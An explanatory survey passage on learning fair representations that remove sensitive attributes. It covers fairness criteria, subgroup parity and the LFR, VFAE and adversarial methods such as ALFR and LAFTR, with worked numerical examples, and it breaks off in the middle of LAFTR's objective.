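# Learning fair representations whose sensitive attributes can be chosen after training

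## What is a fair representation, and what can be left open until after training?

A fair representation is an encoding of data about people that drops information on a sensitive attribute (a property such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not depend) and keeps as much as possible of everything else. Machine-learning programs, which learn from past records, now help to filter loan applicants and inform bail and parole decisions, and those records often reflect past discrimination. One can correct the data that all these programs learn from instead of correcting each program. A function called the encoder turns a person's record into the representation, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The predictors that people later train on it are called downstream classifiers. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the approach to LFR,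 a 2013 method by Zemel and colleagues, and say that other parties may "in principle" use such data without any risk of disparate outcomes.

### Owners and vendors

The "other parties" come from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which starts from a newspaper report about an advertising network. The network gathered browsing histories, locations and shopping habits and sorted people into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", held people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The credit card company Capital One used the group to decide which card to show a visitor, which raised the fear that it would steer members of minorities toward worse offers. Dwork and colleagues call the network the data owner and the company the vendor, and they trust only the owner.

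The owner usually cannot inspect the vendor's classifier and may not know what the vendor predicts. Pitassi and Zemel (2019), in *Approaches to Fair Classification*, assume an unknown, untrusted vendor who cannot be audited. The owner controls only the data it releases, so fairness has to be built into that data beforehand. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, add a regulator. In their setup, a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank uses it to make loan decisions, and a government authority receives the bureau's guarantees about fairness. The bureau needs no access to the bank's loan records, which may be proprietary.

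*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, from an adversarial vendor, who sets out to discriminate. Guarding against the adversarial vendor is enough, because the indifferent one cannot discriminate more than the representation allows. *FARE* (2022) accordingly extends the fairness guarantee to every classifier a customer might train, even one built to discriminate.

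### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the sensitive column and releasing the rest of the data does not ensure fairness, because other features can reveal the attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. A feature that reveals the attribute through correlation is called a proxy, and neighborhood is the standard example. Suppose a town has 100 residents from each of two groups, 80 of the first group and 20 of the second live east of the river, and a bank lends only in the east. The bank approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, even though its files have no group column. Lending by neighborhood in this way is a historical practice known as redlining.

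Deleting the neighborhood too would help in the town, but proxies are often spread thinly over many features. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Months of online activity can likewise encode an attribute even when no single column reveals it, and without the owner or the vendor noticing.

So the owner needs a property of the whole representation. Write A for the attribute and Z for the representation. Z is independent of A if Z has the same distribution in every group, so that seeing someone's vector tells you nothing about which group they belong to. A vendor's classifier g takes Z and outputs a prediction Ŷ = g(Z), and a function of something independent of A is itself independent of A. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) gives the proof in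 terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and equals zero exactly when they are independent. Processing cannot create information, so

0 ≤ I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; Z) = 0.

Every group therefore receives positive predictions at the same rate, whatever g is and whatever the vendor wants to predict. The proof assumes that the vendor uses only Z, so the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a bank combines the vectors with addresses it already has.

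Trained encoders usually produce a representation Z that is close to independent of the sensitive attribute, but not fully independent. McNamara and colleagues show how near-independence limits the gap between the two groups' positive rates. Any yes-or-no decision can be treated as a guess at group membership, and the gap equals one minus twice the average of that guess's error rates in the two groups. If the best possible guesser using Z has an average error rate of 40%, no decision made from Z can have a gap above 0.2.

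### Three criteria on one table

Equal positive rates are only one idea of fairness. Take a classifier that approves loans for two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Would repay | Approved among these | Would default | Approved among these | Approved in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 10 | 55 |
| Group 1 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 6 | 36 |

The share of a group for whom the outcome is true is its base rate, here 60% and 40%.

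Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions. The rates are 55% and 36%, so the gap, ΔDP, is 0.19.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means equal true positive rates (approvals among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (approvals among those who would default) across groups. The true positive rates are 45/60 and 30/40, both 75%. The false positive rates are 10/40 and 6/60, or 25% and 10%. Madras and colleagues add the two gaps between groups to get ΔEO, here 0 + 0.15 = 0.15.

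Equal opportunity is half of equalized odds, requiring groups to have equal error rates only among people with one given outcome. Hardt and colleagues use the people who would repay, and the classifier passes with a gap of zero. If we instead use the other outcome, as Madras and colleagues do, the same classifier fails with a gap of 0.15. A claim of equal opportunity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome was used.

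Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can count against a perfect predictor and can be satisfied by a classifier that treats qualified applicants in the two groups differently. The table illustrates both problems. A perfect predictor would approve exactly the 60 and the 40 who repay, so its ΔEO would be zero but its ΔDP would be 0.20, slightly worse than that of the flawed classifier above. Suppose instead that a lender approves the 40 good applicants in group 1 and 40 people at random from group 0. Both approval rates are 40%, so ΔDP is zero, but on average only 24 of the 60 good applicants in group 0 get a loan, compared with all 40 in group 1. ΔEO is 1.0, out of a possible 2.

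These objections are good if the recorded outcome is the true one, but often it isn't. Chouldechova and Roth point out that systems for predicting reoffending learn from arrests, since nobody has data on who commits crimes, and police arrest some populations at higher rates. Applying equalized odds to arrest records would treat the skewed records as correct. Demographic parity doesn't use the records, and McNamara and colleagues prefer it partly for this reason. It also suits an owner who doesn't know the vendor's task, because the owner can make Z independent of A without seeing an outcome. When base rates differ, no useful classifier meets both demographic parity and equalized odds.

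### Subgroups

All three criteria compare groups along one attribute at a time. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this can miss. For example, two yes-or-no attributes could divide a population into four equal cells, and a classifier could approve only the cells (0,0) and (1,1).

| | Second attribute = 0 | Second attribute = 1 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
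| First attribute = 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| First attribute = 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A subgroup is a group defined by several attributes together, and subgroup parity requires equal positive rates across all subgroups. For example, a classifier might approve all black men and white women and refuse all black women and white men. If the four subgroups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each gender, so the classifier satisfies parity on each attribute alone but violates subgroup parity.

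Representations can have the same problem. An encoder could output a single bit recording whether a person's two attributes match. That bit is independent of race and of gender separately, but a vendor who bases approvals on it reproduces the table exactly. Independence from each attribute separately is therefore not enough, and Z has to be independent of the attributes jointly. Joint independence also guarantees independence from every smaller set of attributes, as the 2019 mutual information proof notes.

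Kearns and colleagues found violations like those in the four-cell table when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness algorithms, including adversarial ones, are often fair on each attribute separately but substantially unfair to subgroups. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) counts 2k groups for k yes-or-no attributes taken one at a time, 2^k full combinations, and 3^k groups if each attribute may also be left unspecified. For five attributes, that is 10, 32 and 243. Some limit on which subgroups count is necessary, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the "subgroup" of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues consider only subgroups that simple rules can describe, and weight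 each gap by the subgroup's share of the population.

### Autoencoders and probes

An encoder that mapped everyone to the same vector would satisfy demographic parity perfectly but be useless, so training must also reward keeping information. An owner who doesn't know the vendors' tasks can't reward accurate prediction of their outcomes, and usually rewards reconstruction instead. An autoencoder joins the encoder to a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the original record x from its vector z, and training adjusts both networks to bring the rebuilt record close to x.

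A variational autoencoder does this with probabilities. For each record the encoder outputs a distribution over vectors, q(z|x), usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance in every coordinate. The decoder turns a vector drawn from that distribution into a distribution over records, p(x|z). The designer also fixes a prior, p(z), which is the distribution that vectors should follow before anyone has looked at a record; the standard choice is a Gaussian with independent coordinates. Ideally training would maximize log p(x), the log-likelihood that the model assigns to the data, but this means averaging over every possible z. Training maximizes a lower bound instead:

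log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the average E runs over vectors drawn from q(z|x). The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs well. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior and is zero when they coincide. An encoder that ignores its input can bring the divergence to zero, but reconstruction then collapses, so a good model has to compromise.

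Fairness methods add terms to this bound. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) adds a penalty that pushes one known attribute out of z. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019), by Creager, Madras and colleagues, introduces the FFVAE, which reserves separate coordinates for separate attributes. A representation is disentangled when different coordinates carry different, statistically independent factors.

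To check the result, one trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from the finished representation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, probed a movie recommender whose user vectors came only from records of which users had interacted with which films. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The probe reached 0.77 for gender, which is a good measure of how well viewing history serves as a proxy for it. After Li and colleagues trained filters to remove the attribute, a new probe reached 0.54. The information that a probe can still recover is called leakage. *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021) defines leakage as the accuracy of the best probe in a set, and the choice of set matters a great deal. A weak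 probe makes any representation appear free of the attribute, and Chouldechova and Roth warn that a vendor with a stronger model than the owner's may recover what the owner thought had been removed.

### Four choices that training may or may not settle

A fair representation depends on the choice of prediction task, fairness criterion and sensitive attribute, and on how strongly information about that attribute is removed. Methods differ in which of these choices they fix during training.

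Fair representations have been released from the beginning so that the task could be chosen after training. The guarantees of McNamara and colleagues hold for any target.

The choice of fairness criterion is harder to postpone until after training. Madras and colleagues train their encoder against an adversary, a network that learns to predict the sensitive attribute while the encoder learns to prevent this. The adversary's objective depends on whether they want demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity, so the data owner must choose a criterion before training. *Fair Representation* (2021) poses a more ambitious problem, in which the owner releases only the representation Z and wants several group criteria to hold approximately for outcomes and predictions that nobody has specified yet.

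Most of the methods up to 2018 also fix the sensitive attribute before training. Creager and colleagues criticize such encoders because they adapt to new tasks but not to new attributes, and because a badly chosen attribute can hurt every later prediction. The choice may also need to wait because it depends on the user. Li and colleagues note that one user may not want gender to influence recommendations while another cares only about age. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022) uses a separate small subnetwork to remove each attribute on demand. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, work with models that read a few labeled rows of a new table and predict the remaining rows without further training. In their example, a bank predicting income marks gender as the sensitive column in those rows, and the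 model suppresses gender and its proxies. This works because any column could be treated as sensitive during pretraining.

With the same model, the bank can choose after training which attribute to remove, but not how strongly to remove it. A weight λ in the training objective sets the strength, and Kenfack and colleagues pretrained separate versions with λ at 0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25. To get a different balance of fairness and accuracy, the bank has to switch to another version.

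A method that fixes the sensitive attributes before training may need a separate encoder for every combination of them. In the simplest scheme that Li and colleagues describe, age and gender call for three filters: one for age, one for gender and one for both. In general, k attributes have 2^k − 1 nonempty combinations, so a fixed-attribute method may need 31 encoders for five attributes and 1,023 for ten. Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*, consider the resources needed to train and store them all unacceptable. If each of five attributes also has three possible strengths, the number of encoders rises from 31 to 4^5 − 1, or 1,023.

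One option is to train a single encoder that removes all five attributes jointly. By the independence argument, its representation is fair for every subset, but removing each attribute also removes its proxies, which can reduce accuracy. A hospital that must not let race affect a diagnosis may badly need age, which it cannot recover from a representation that has lost both. Zhu and colleagues note more generally that erasing a sensitive attribute also erases whatever information it shares with the attributes one meant to keep. This problem motivates what Creager and colleagues call flexible fairness, in which users can make a simple change to a single trained representation to remove any chosen subset of attributes and keep the rest.

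## How did the first methods remove one attribute?

The first learned encoders remove one attribute, which the trainer must choose before training. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the earliest, LFR (Learned Fair Representations), which builds on the owner-and-vendor scheme of Dwork and colleagues. That scheme required someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, and it mapped a fixed list of people to representations without giving a rule for anyone new. LFR learns a rule that applies to anyone, and it learns part of the similarity measure.

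In a talk with the same title ten years later, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier version of the method. An encoder turned each record into a code, a second network rebuilt the record from the code, and a third predicted the attribute from the code. Training alternated between the encoder and the other two networks and was unstable. Adversarial methods such as LAFTR later returned to this design, but in 2013 the group settled for a simpler representation that can take only a few values.

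### LFR: prototypes and three losses

LFR places K points, the prototypes, in the same space as people's records. It then assigns each person to every prototype with some probability, which is higher for nearer prototypes. For a record x and prototypes v₁ to v_K, the probability of prototype k is

M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)), where d(x, v) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_i)².

The weight α_i sets how much feature i counts in the distance. The K probabilities add up to one and together form the person's representation. Edwards and Storkey (2015) describe the result as "fair clustering" in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*.

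Training adjusts the prototypes, the feature weights and one number w_k per prototype, between 0 and 1, which is the predicted chance of a positive outcome for people at that prototype. It minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λz·Lz + λx·Lx + λy·Ly.

The parity loss Lz is the absolute difference between the two groups' average M_k, summed over all K prototypes. It is zero when the groups use every prototype equally often. The reconstruction loss Lx is the squared error between each record and the record rebuilt from the prototypes, x̂ = Σ_k M_k(x)·v_k. The prediction loss Ly is the log loss between a person's true outcome and the score ŷ = Σ_k M_k(x)·w_k. The designer picks the three weights λ, and λz controls how strongly LFR removes the attribute.

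### A worked example

Four people in the divided town from the previous section apply for a loan. For simplicity, everyone in group 0 lives in the east and everyone in group 1 lives in the west. In each group, one applicant paid past debts on time and will repay the new loan, while the other did not pay on time. Each record has two features, "east" and "paid", coded 0 or 1, and both have a weight α of 4. There are two prototypes.

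Suppose first that the prototypes are at (east 1, paid 0.5) and (east 0, paid 0.5), which sorts people by neighborhood. An eastern applicant who paid is at distance 1 from the eastern prototype and 5 from the western one, so they get the eastern prototype with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. Now suppose the prototypes are at (east 0.5, paid 1) and (east 0.5, paid 0), which sorts people by payment record.

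| Applicant | Group | East | Paid | Probability of the "east" prototype, sorting by neighborhood | Probability of the "paid" prototype, sorting by payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Sorting by neighborhood gives the two groups almost opposite assignments. It also can't predict repayment, because each prototype holds one person who will repay and one who won't, so the best available score is 0.5 for everyone. Sorting by payment gives both groups an average assignment of 0.5 to each prototype.

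| | Parity loss Lz | Reconstruction loss Lx | Prediction loss Ly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting by neighborhood | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| Sorting by payment | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Each arrangement reconstructs one feature well and discards the other, so the reconstruction losses are equal. The other two losses are both lower for sorting by payment, so the representation keeps the payment record and drops the neighborhood.

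The example is easy for LFR because both groups have the same share of good payers. If applicant 3 had also failed to pay, sorting by payment would give group 0 an average of 0.5 on the "paid" prototype and group 1 an average of 0.02, so the parity loss would be 0.96. Training could then lower the parity loss only by moving the prototypes closer together or giving the payment record less weight, and either change would make the predictions worse.

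### What the parity proof covers

Zemel and colleagues prove that equal assignment rates lead to fair decisions, which none of the three losses measures directly. A member's score is Σ_k M_k(x)·w_k, so a group's average score is Σ_k w_k times the group's average M_k. If both groups have the same average M_k for every k, they have the same average score, whatever the numbers w_k are. Otherwise, the gap in average scores is at most half the parity loss Lz, because every w_k lies between 0 and 1 and the differences in assignment rates sum to zero.

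The proof covers only average scores, and only scores that are weighted sums of the probabilities. Vendors usually turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, and they may use other kinds of classifier. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, by Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, has a counterexample. Suppose half of group 0 has a probability of 0.98 for the "paid" prototype and half has 0.02, while everyone in group 1 has exactly 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the parity loss is zero. But a lender who approves people above 0.9 approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, and one who approves people between 0.4 and 0.6 approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

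An owner could close this gap by drawing one prototype for each person according to that person's probabilities and releasing only the drawn prototype. Equal averages then mean that both groups receive each prototype at the same rate, so the release is independent of the attribute and the guarantee from the previous section holds for every classifier, but the draw adds noise to each person's data. When Zemel and colleagues reused the representation, they passed on the probabilities rather than a single draw.

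### The German, Adult and Health experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets that later papers also used. German Credit has 1,000 bank customers, the outcome is good or bad credit, and the sensitive attribute is age. Adult has 45,222 people from census data, the outcome is an income above $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Heritage Health has 147,473 patients, the outcome is whether a patient spends any days in the hospital in a given year, and the sensitive attribute is being over 65.

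They compared LFR with ordinary logistic regression and two methods for training fair classifiers: naive Bayes trained on labels altered to equalize the groups, and logistic regression with a penalty on dependence between predictions and the attribute. They fixed λx at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two weights, as well as 0 for λz. They then used separate validation data to choose the model with either the smallest gap in positive predictions or the highest accuracy minus that gap. Under both rules, LFR reached very small gaps with fairly high accuracy on all three datasets. The altered-label method did well on Adult but much worse on Health.

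LFR was also the most consistent method on each dataset, meaning that it gave people predictions close to those of their nearest neighbors in the data. Zemel and colleagues wanted consistency because a method can equalize rates between groups and still treat individuals arbitrarily. They think the reconstruction loss is the likely reason LFR was more consistent.

Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) measured LFR's performance in *Learning Representational Disparities*. They reimplemented the method, checked their version against the original figures for the German and Adult datasets, and averaged their results over ten data splits.

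| | Gap in positive rates | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.015 | 0.594 |
| Adult | 0.012 | 0.655 |
| Health | 0.002 | 0.690 |

The gaps are tiny, but the accuracy is poor. About 15% of the Health patients go to the hospital, so predicting "no" for everybody would be about 85% accurate with no gap. Ravishankar and colleagues' own method scored 0.846 on Health, with a gap of 0.003.

An earlier paper, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), also reports better accuracy than LFR's published results on German and Adult at any given level of fairness. Its method repairs the features of the data directly. But even before any repair, its logistic regression was more accurate and fairer than Zemel and colleagues' baseline, so part of the lead probably comes from a better starting point.

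### Was the attribute gone?

To check whether the attribute had been removed, Zemel and colleagues trained a probe to predict it from the representation. The probe's accuracy fell a long way toward the 0.5 of random guessing on all three datasets. They also measured parity on test data. On Adult, the rates at which men and women used any prototype differed by at most 0.27 percentage points. They conclude that the representation has lost essentially all information about the attribute.

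This conclusion is right for the randomly drawn prototype. For the probabilities, neither check can detect the counterexample above, because the parity measure compares only averages and the probe computes only a weighted sum. Louizos and colleagues trained LFR with 50 prototypes and tested its codes with a random forest, a probe that combines many decision trees and can detect nonlinear patterns. On Adult, the forest recovered the sensitive attribute, even though LFR had the smallest gap in predictions of all the methods they compared.

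### The first transfer test

Zemel and colleagues also ran the first small test of whether a representation works for outcomes absent from training. They deleted age from the Adult records and trained LFR with gender as the sensitive attribute and income as the outcome. They then trained one linear predictor of age on the resulting probabilities and another on the original records. Using the probabilities instead of the original records reduced accuracy by less than 7% and the gap between predictions for men and women by more than 97%.

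The result is encouraging, but it covers one dataset and one new outcome. The predictor was also linear, the case the parity proof covers, so a small gap was expected. Many later papers test even less. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) criticize recent work for judging encoders mainly on the training task, which rewards an encoder for discarding everything that task doesn't need.

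### Separate weights for each group

The full version of LFR learns a separate set of feature weights α for each group, so its distance measure can emphasize different features for each. Zemel and colleagues justify this with the example of university admissions, where high grades in economics might predict success in one community and excellence in sports might do so in another. On the Adult dataset, the weights differed most for the feature "never married", which had a larger weight for women.

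But the encoder needs each new person's group as an input, because the group determines which weights it uses. A lender that is not allowed to record gender could not use this version.

### The variational fair autoencoder

A set of K probabilities can hold only so much about a person. The variational fair autoencoder, or VFAE, replaces it with a continuous vector z, using the variational autoencoder described in the previous section. Louizos and colleagues made one central change, which was to give the sensitive attribute a to the decoder. The training bound becomes

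log p(x|a) ≥ E[log p(x|z, a)] − KL(q(z|x, a) ‖ p(z)).

Because the decoder receives a separately, z does not need to contain it. In the town, the decoder can reconstruct the neighborhood from the group alone, so z needs only the payment record. Storing the group in z would increase the divergence term without improving the reconstruction, so training favors a z without the attribute. For two groups of equal size, the increase in divergence averages at least ln 2 (about 0.69) per person if z determines the group exactly.

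The encoder receives a too, so VFAE, like the full LFR, needs to know the group of each new person.

### A second latent layer for the label

The bound above does not include the outcome y. If y depends on the attribute a, removing a can also remove much of what predicts y. Louizos and colleagues warn that the representation could become random or degenerate with respect to y.

The variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) adds a second layer of latent variables so that the representation keeps information about the label. In its generative model, a label y and a vector z₂ together produce z₁, and z₁ and the attribute a together produce the record x. The encoder computes z₁ from x and a, predicts y from z₁ with a logistic regression, and computes z₂ from z₁ and y. Downstream tasks use z₁, while z₂ holds the variation in z₁ that the label doesn't explain. A further term in the objective, with weight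 α, rewards correct predictions of y from z₁ (this α is unrelated to LFR's feature weights). Where labels are missing, the model uses its own predictions, so VFAE can learn from partly labeled data.

This addition also brings back some information about the attribute. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay a loan, and that z₁ predicts repayment perfectly. If the groups are the same size, guessing "group 0" for everyone who would repay and "group 1" for everyone else is right 60% of the time. The prior for z₁ is independent of a, but the bound doesn't force the vectors the encoder produces to be independent of it. Louizos and colleagues kept α at 1 on the three fairness datasets because the label and the attribute are correlated there. They used 200 on a dataset of face photographs, where the two are not correlated.

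### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

To reduce what still leaks through, VFAE adds a penalty on any difference between the two groups' distributions of z₁. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. For N₀ vectors z from group 0 and N₁ vectors z′ from group 1,

MMD = (1/N₀²) Σ_n Σ_m k(z_n, z_m) + (1/N₁²) Σ_n Σ_m k(z′_n, z′_m) − (2/(N₀N₁)) Σ_n Σ_m k(z_n, z′_m).

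The kernel k measures how similar two vectors are. With the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), identical vectors score 1 and distant ones score close to 0. MMD is the average similarity within group 0, plus the average similarity within group 1, minus twice the average similarity across the groups. With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

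The MMD penalty detects differences that LFR's parity loss misses. Suppose two people in group 0 have codes 0 and 1, two people in group 1 both have code 0.5, and γ is 4. Both groups have the same average code, so comparing averages shows no difference. The average similarity is 0.509 within group 0, 1 within group 1, and 0.368 across the groups. MMD is 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.77, far from zero.

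VFAE training maximizes the bound minus β times the MMD. Louizos and colleagues tuned β on validation data. If the attribute has more than two values, they compute the MMD between each group's vectors and everyone's vectors, then add up the results.

The exact formula compares every pair of people in each batch of training data. Louizos and colleagues avoid this with random Fourier features, which turn each vector into D numbers:

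ψ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(√(2γ)·zW + b).

W is a matrix of random draws from a standard Gaussian, and b is a vector of random offsets between 0 and 2π. The inner product of ψ(z) and ψ(z′) equals the kernel k(z, z′) on average, so the squared distance between the two groups' average ψ approximates the MMD without comparing pairs. Louizos and colleagues used D = 500. Their formula has √(2/γ) instead of the √(2γ) used here, but √(2/γ) is correct for a kernel that divides by γ, not for the one they define.

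### What VFAE achieved

Louizos and colleagues tested VFAE on the German, Adult and Health datasets, using the same data splits as Zemel and colleagues. They compared it with the original features, LFR, and the same autoencoder without the MMD penalty. They probed each representation with a logistic regression and a random forest.

On Adult, LFR had the best accuracy and the smallest gap in predictions between the groups, but the random forest could recover the attribute from its codes. VFAE hid the attribute best and kept most of the predictive information. Adding the MMD penalty considerably reduced the gap in predictions. On German, the probes could recover little of the attribute from any of the representations, but LFR's predictions differed more between the groups than those of either autoencoder.

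The Health dataset is of little use for comparing accuracy, because every classifier predicted that nobody would go to the hospital. The penalty did help remove the attribute. Both probes recovered it from the autoencoder's vectors when there was no penalty, but only the random forest did better than chance with the penalty, as with LFR.

Louizos and colleagues also noticed that predictions made from a random sample of the encoder's distribution hid the attribute better than predictions made from its mean. For example, if the encoder outputs a single coordinate with a mean of 0.1 for group 0 and −0.1 for group 1, a probe that receives the means can always identify the group. If the standard deviation is 1 and the probe receives samples instead, it is right only about 54% of the time. An owner who releases the means because they are less noisy may therefore reveal the attribute that training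 had hidden.

In the face photographs, the attribute to remove was irrelevant to the outcome. The task was to identify 38 people, and the attribute was the direction of the light, which had five values. VFAE raised identification accuracy from 78% to about 85%. The logistic regression's accuracy in predicting the light direction fell from 96% to 57%, which is still a lot of leakage for five directions.

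### Which attribute was it?

Zemel and colleagues use age as the sensitive attribute for the German dataset and gender for Adult, but the VFAE paper's description of the data lists gender for German and age for Adult. Both papers use age for Health.

The VFAE description is probably a mistake. The paper reports using the earlier data splits, and its plot of the Adult representations colors the points by male and female. Zemel and Kevin Swersky are authors of both papers, and the 2023 talk again lists age for German and gender for Adult. The same passage of the VFAE paper also misdescribes Adult's outcome as having over $50,000 in an account, rather than earning over $50,000 a year. Because the text and the plot conflict, anyone who reruns these experiments should state which attribute they used.

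### What each method fixes in advance

| | LFR | VFAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | K probabilities | Continuous vector, with 30 or 50 coordinates in the fairness experiments |
| Sensitive attribute | Fixed by the parity loss | Fixed by the encoder, the decoder and the MMD penalty |
| Strength of removal | Fixed by λz | Fixed by β |
| Fairness criterion | Demographic parity | Demographic parity |
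| Outcome used in training | One label | One label, which can be missing for some people |
| Group of each new person | Needed if the groups have separate feature weights | Needed by the encoder |

Changing any of the first four rows requires retraining. Only the downstream task can be chosen after training, and even then the representation favors the label used in training.

Building in demographic parity as the criterion can also do harm. Ravishankar and colleagues consider decisions that lead to a later outcome, such as a housing agency giving out vouchers that help people find homes. In one experiment on Adult, with a simulated later outcome, the two groups initially had equal outcomes because a disparity in the decisions canceled an opposite one in the later step. After LFR evened out the decisions, the outcome gap was 0.11.

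### LFR today

Two open-source fairness libraries, AIF360 and Fairlearn, include LFR. AIF360 defaults to five prototypes and weights of 0.01 for reconstruction, 1 for prediction and 50 for parity. Fairlearn, which added LFR in version 0.13.0 (October 2025, according to the package index piwheels), defaults to two prototypes and a weight of 1 on each loss. Its version needs the sensitive attribute for training but not for encoding new people. LFR results therefore depend heavily on the library and weights used.

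In recent studies LFR mostly serves as a baseline. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight fairness methods on synthetic data, generated with noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. They used AIF360's implementations on four datasets and ran each experiment with 20 random seeds. Among the three methods that change the data before training, LFR had the smallest gaps between groups, often close to zero, but it lost a substantial amount of accuracy. Its results also varied much more from seed to seed. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the learned representations sometimes lost one of the two outcomes entirely, so no classifier could train on them.

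Kenfack and colleagues used LFR as a baseline for their tabular model, FairTFM, in predicting income in Alabama. They had to fit LFR separately for gender, race and age. With gender as the sensitive attribute, classifiers trained on FairTFM's representations were more accurate and fairer than those trained on LFR's. However, they tried values of LFR's trade-off parameter only up to 1. If that parameter was the parity weight, the comparison may not include LFR at its fairest, because Zemel and colleagues tried weights up to 10 and AIF360's default is 50.

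## How can adversarial training make later classifiers fair?

LFR and VFAE both use a fixed formula to measure how much group information remains, and for both, a random forest later recovered information the formula had missed. Adversarial training replaces the formula with an adversary, a network that keeps learning as the encoder changes. If the encoder hides the attribute from one kind of test, the adversary can learn another. The best-known adversarial method is LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations), by Madras and colleagues, but most of its design comes from Edwards and Storkey.

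### The first adversarial encoder

Edwards and Storkey's method, ALFR, has four networks: an encoder, a decoder, a predictor that estimates the outcome, and an adversary that outputs the probability that the person belongs to group 1. The training loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the prediction error and the negative of the adversary's cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is the average of −log(the probability the adversary gave to the person's true group). It is 0.69 for an adversary that always outputs 50% and near zero for one that is confident and correct.

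Ideally the adversary would train to its optimum after every change to the encoder, but that is too slow, so Edwards and Storkey alternate single steps, one for the adversary and one for the other three networks. They have no proof that this converges. They say the encoder gets only weak gradients if the adversary is too good, and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed about 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped.

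ALFR did better than LFR on two datasets, Adult and Diabetes, across most of the tested balances between accuracy and the gap in groups' positive rates. The sensitive attribute on Adult was gender. Diabetes is a set of about 100,000 US hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was whether a patient was white. Each method was trained 100 times with random settings, and the best version was picked for each balance. LFR often got stuck during training, so its results depended on running many versions.

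Many later methods avoid the alternating steps by using a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and colleagues introduced for adapting models to new kinds of data. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which applies it to a text classifier, gives the definition:

forward pass: R(z) = z; backward pass: ∂R/∂z = −λI.

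The gradient reversal layer passes the representation z to the adversary unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder. If increasing one coordinate of z would lower the adversary's loss, ordinary training would make the encoder increase that coordinate, but the reversed gradient makes the encoder decrease it. The adversary's own weights still receive the normal gradient, so one backward pass trains both the encoder and the adversary. λ controls how strongly training pushes the encoder to remove sensitive information.

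### LAFTR's objective

Madras and colleagues keep the four networks but change the adversary's score. They also give the attribute to the decoder, as VFAE does. Write X for a person's record, Y for the outcome, and Z = f(X, A) for the representation that the encoder f produces. The classifier is g, the decoder k and the adversary h. The combined objective is

L = α·L_C(g(Z), Y) + β·L_Dec(k(Z, A), X) + γ·L_Adv(h(Z), A).

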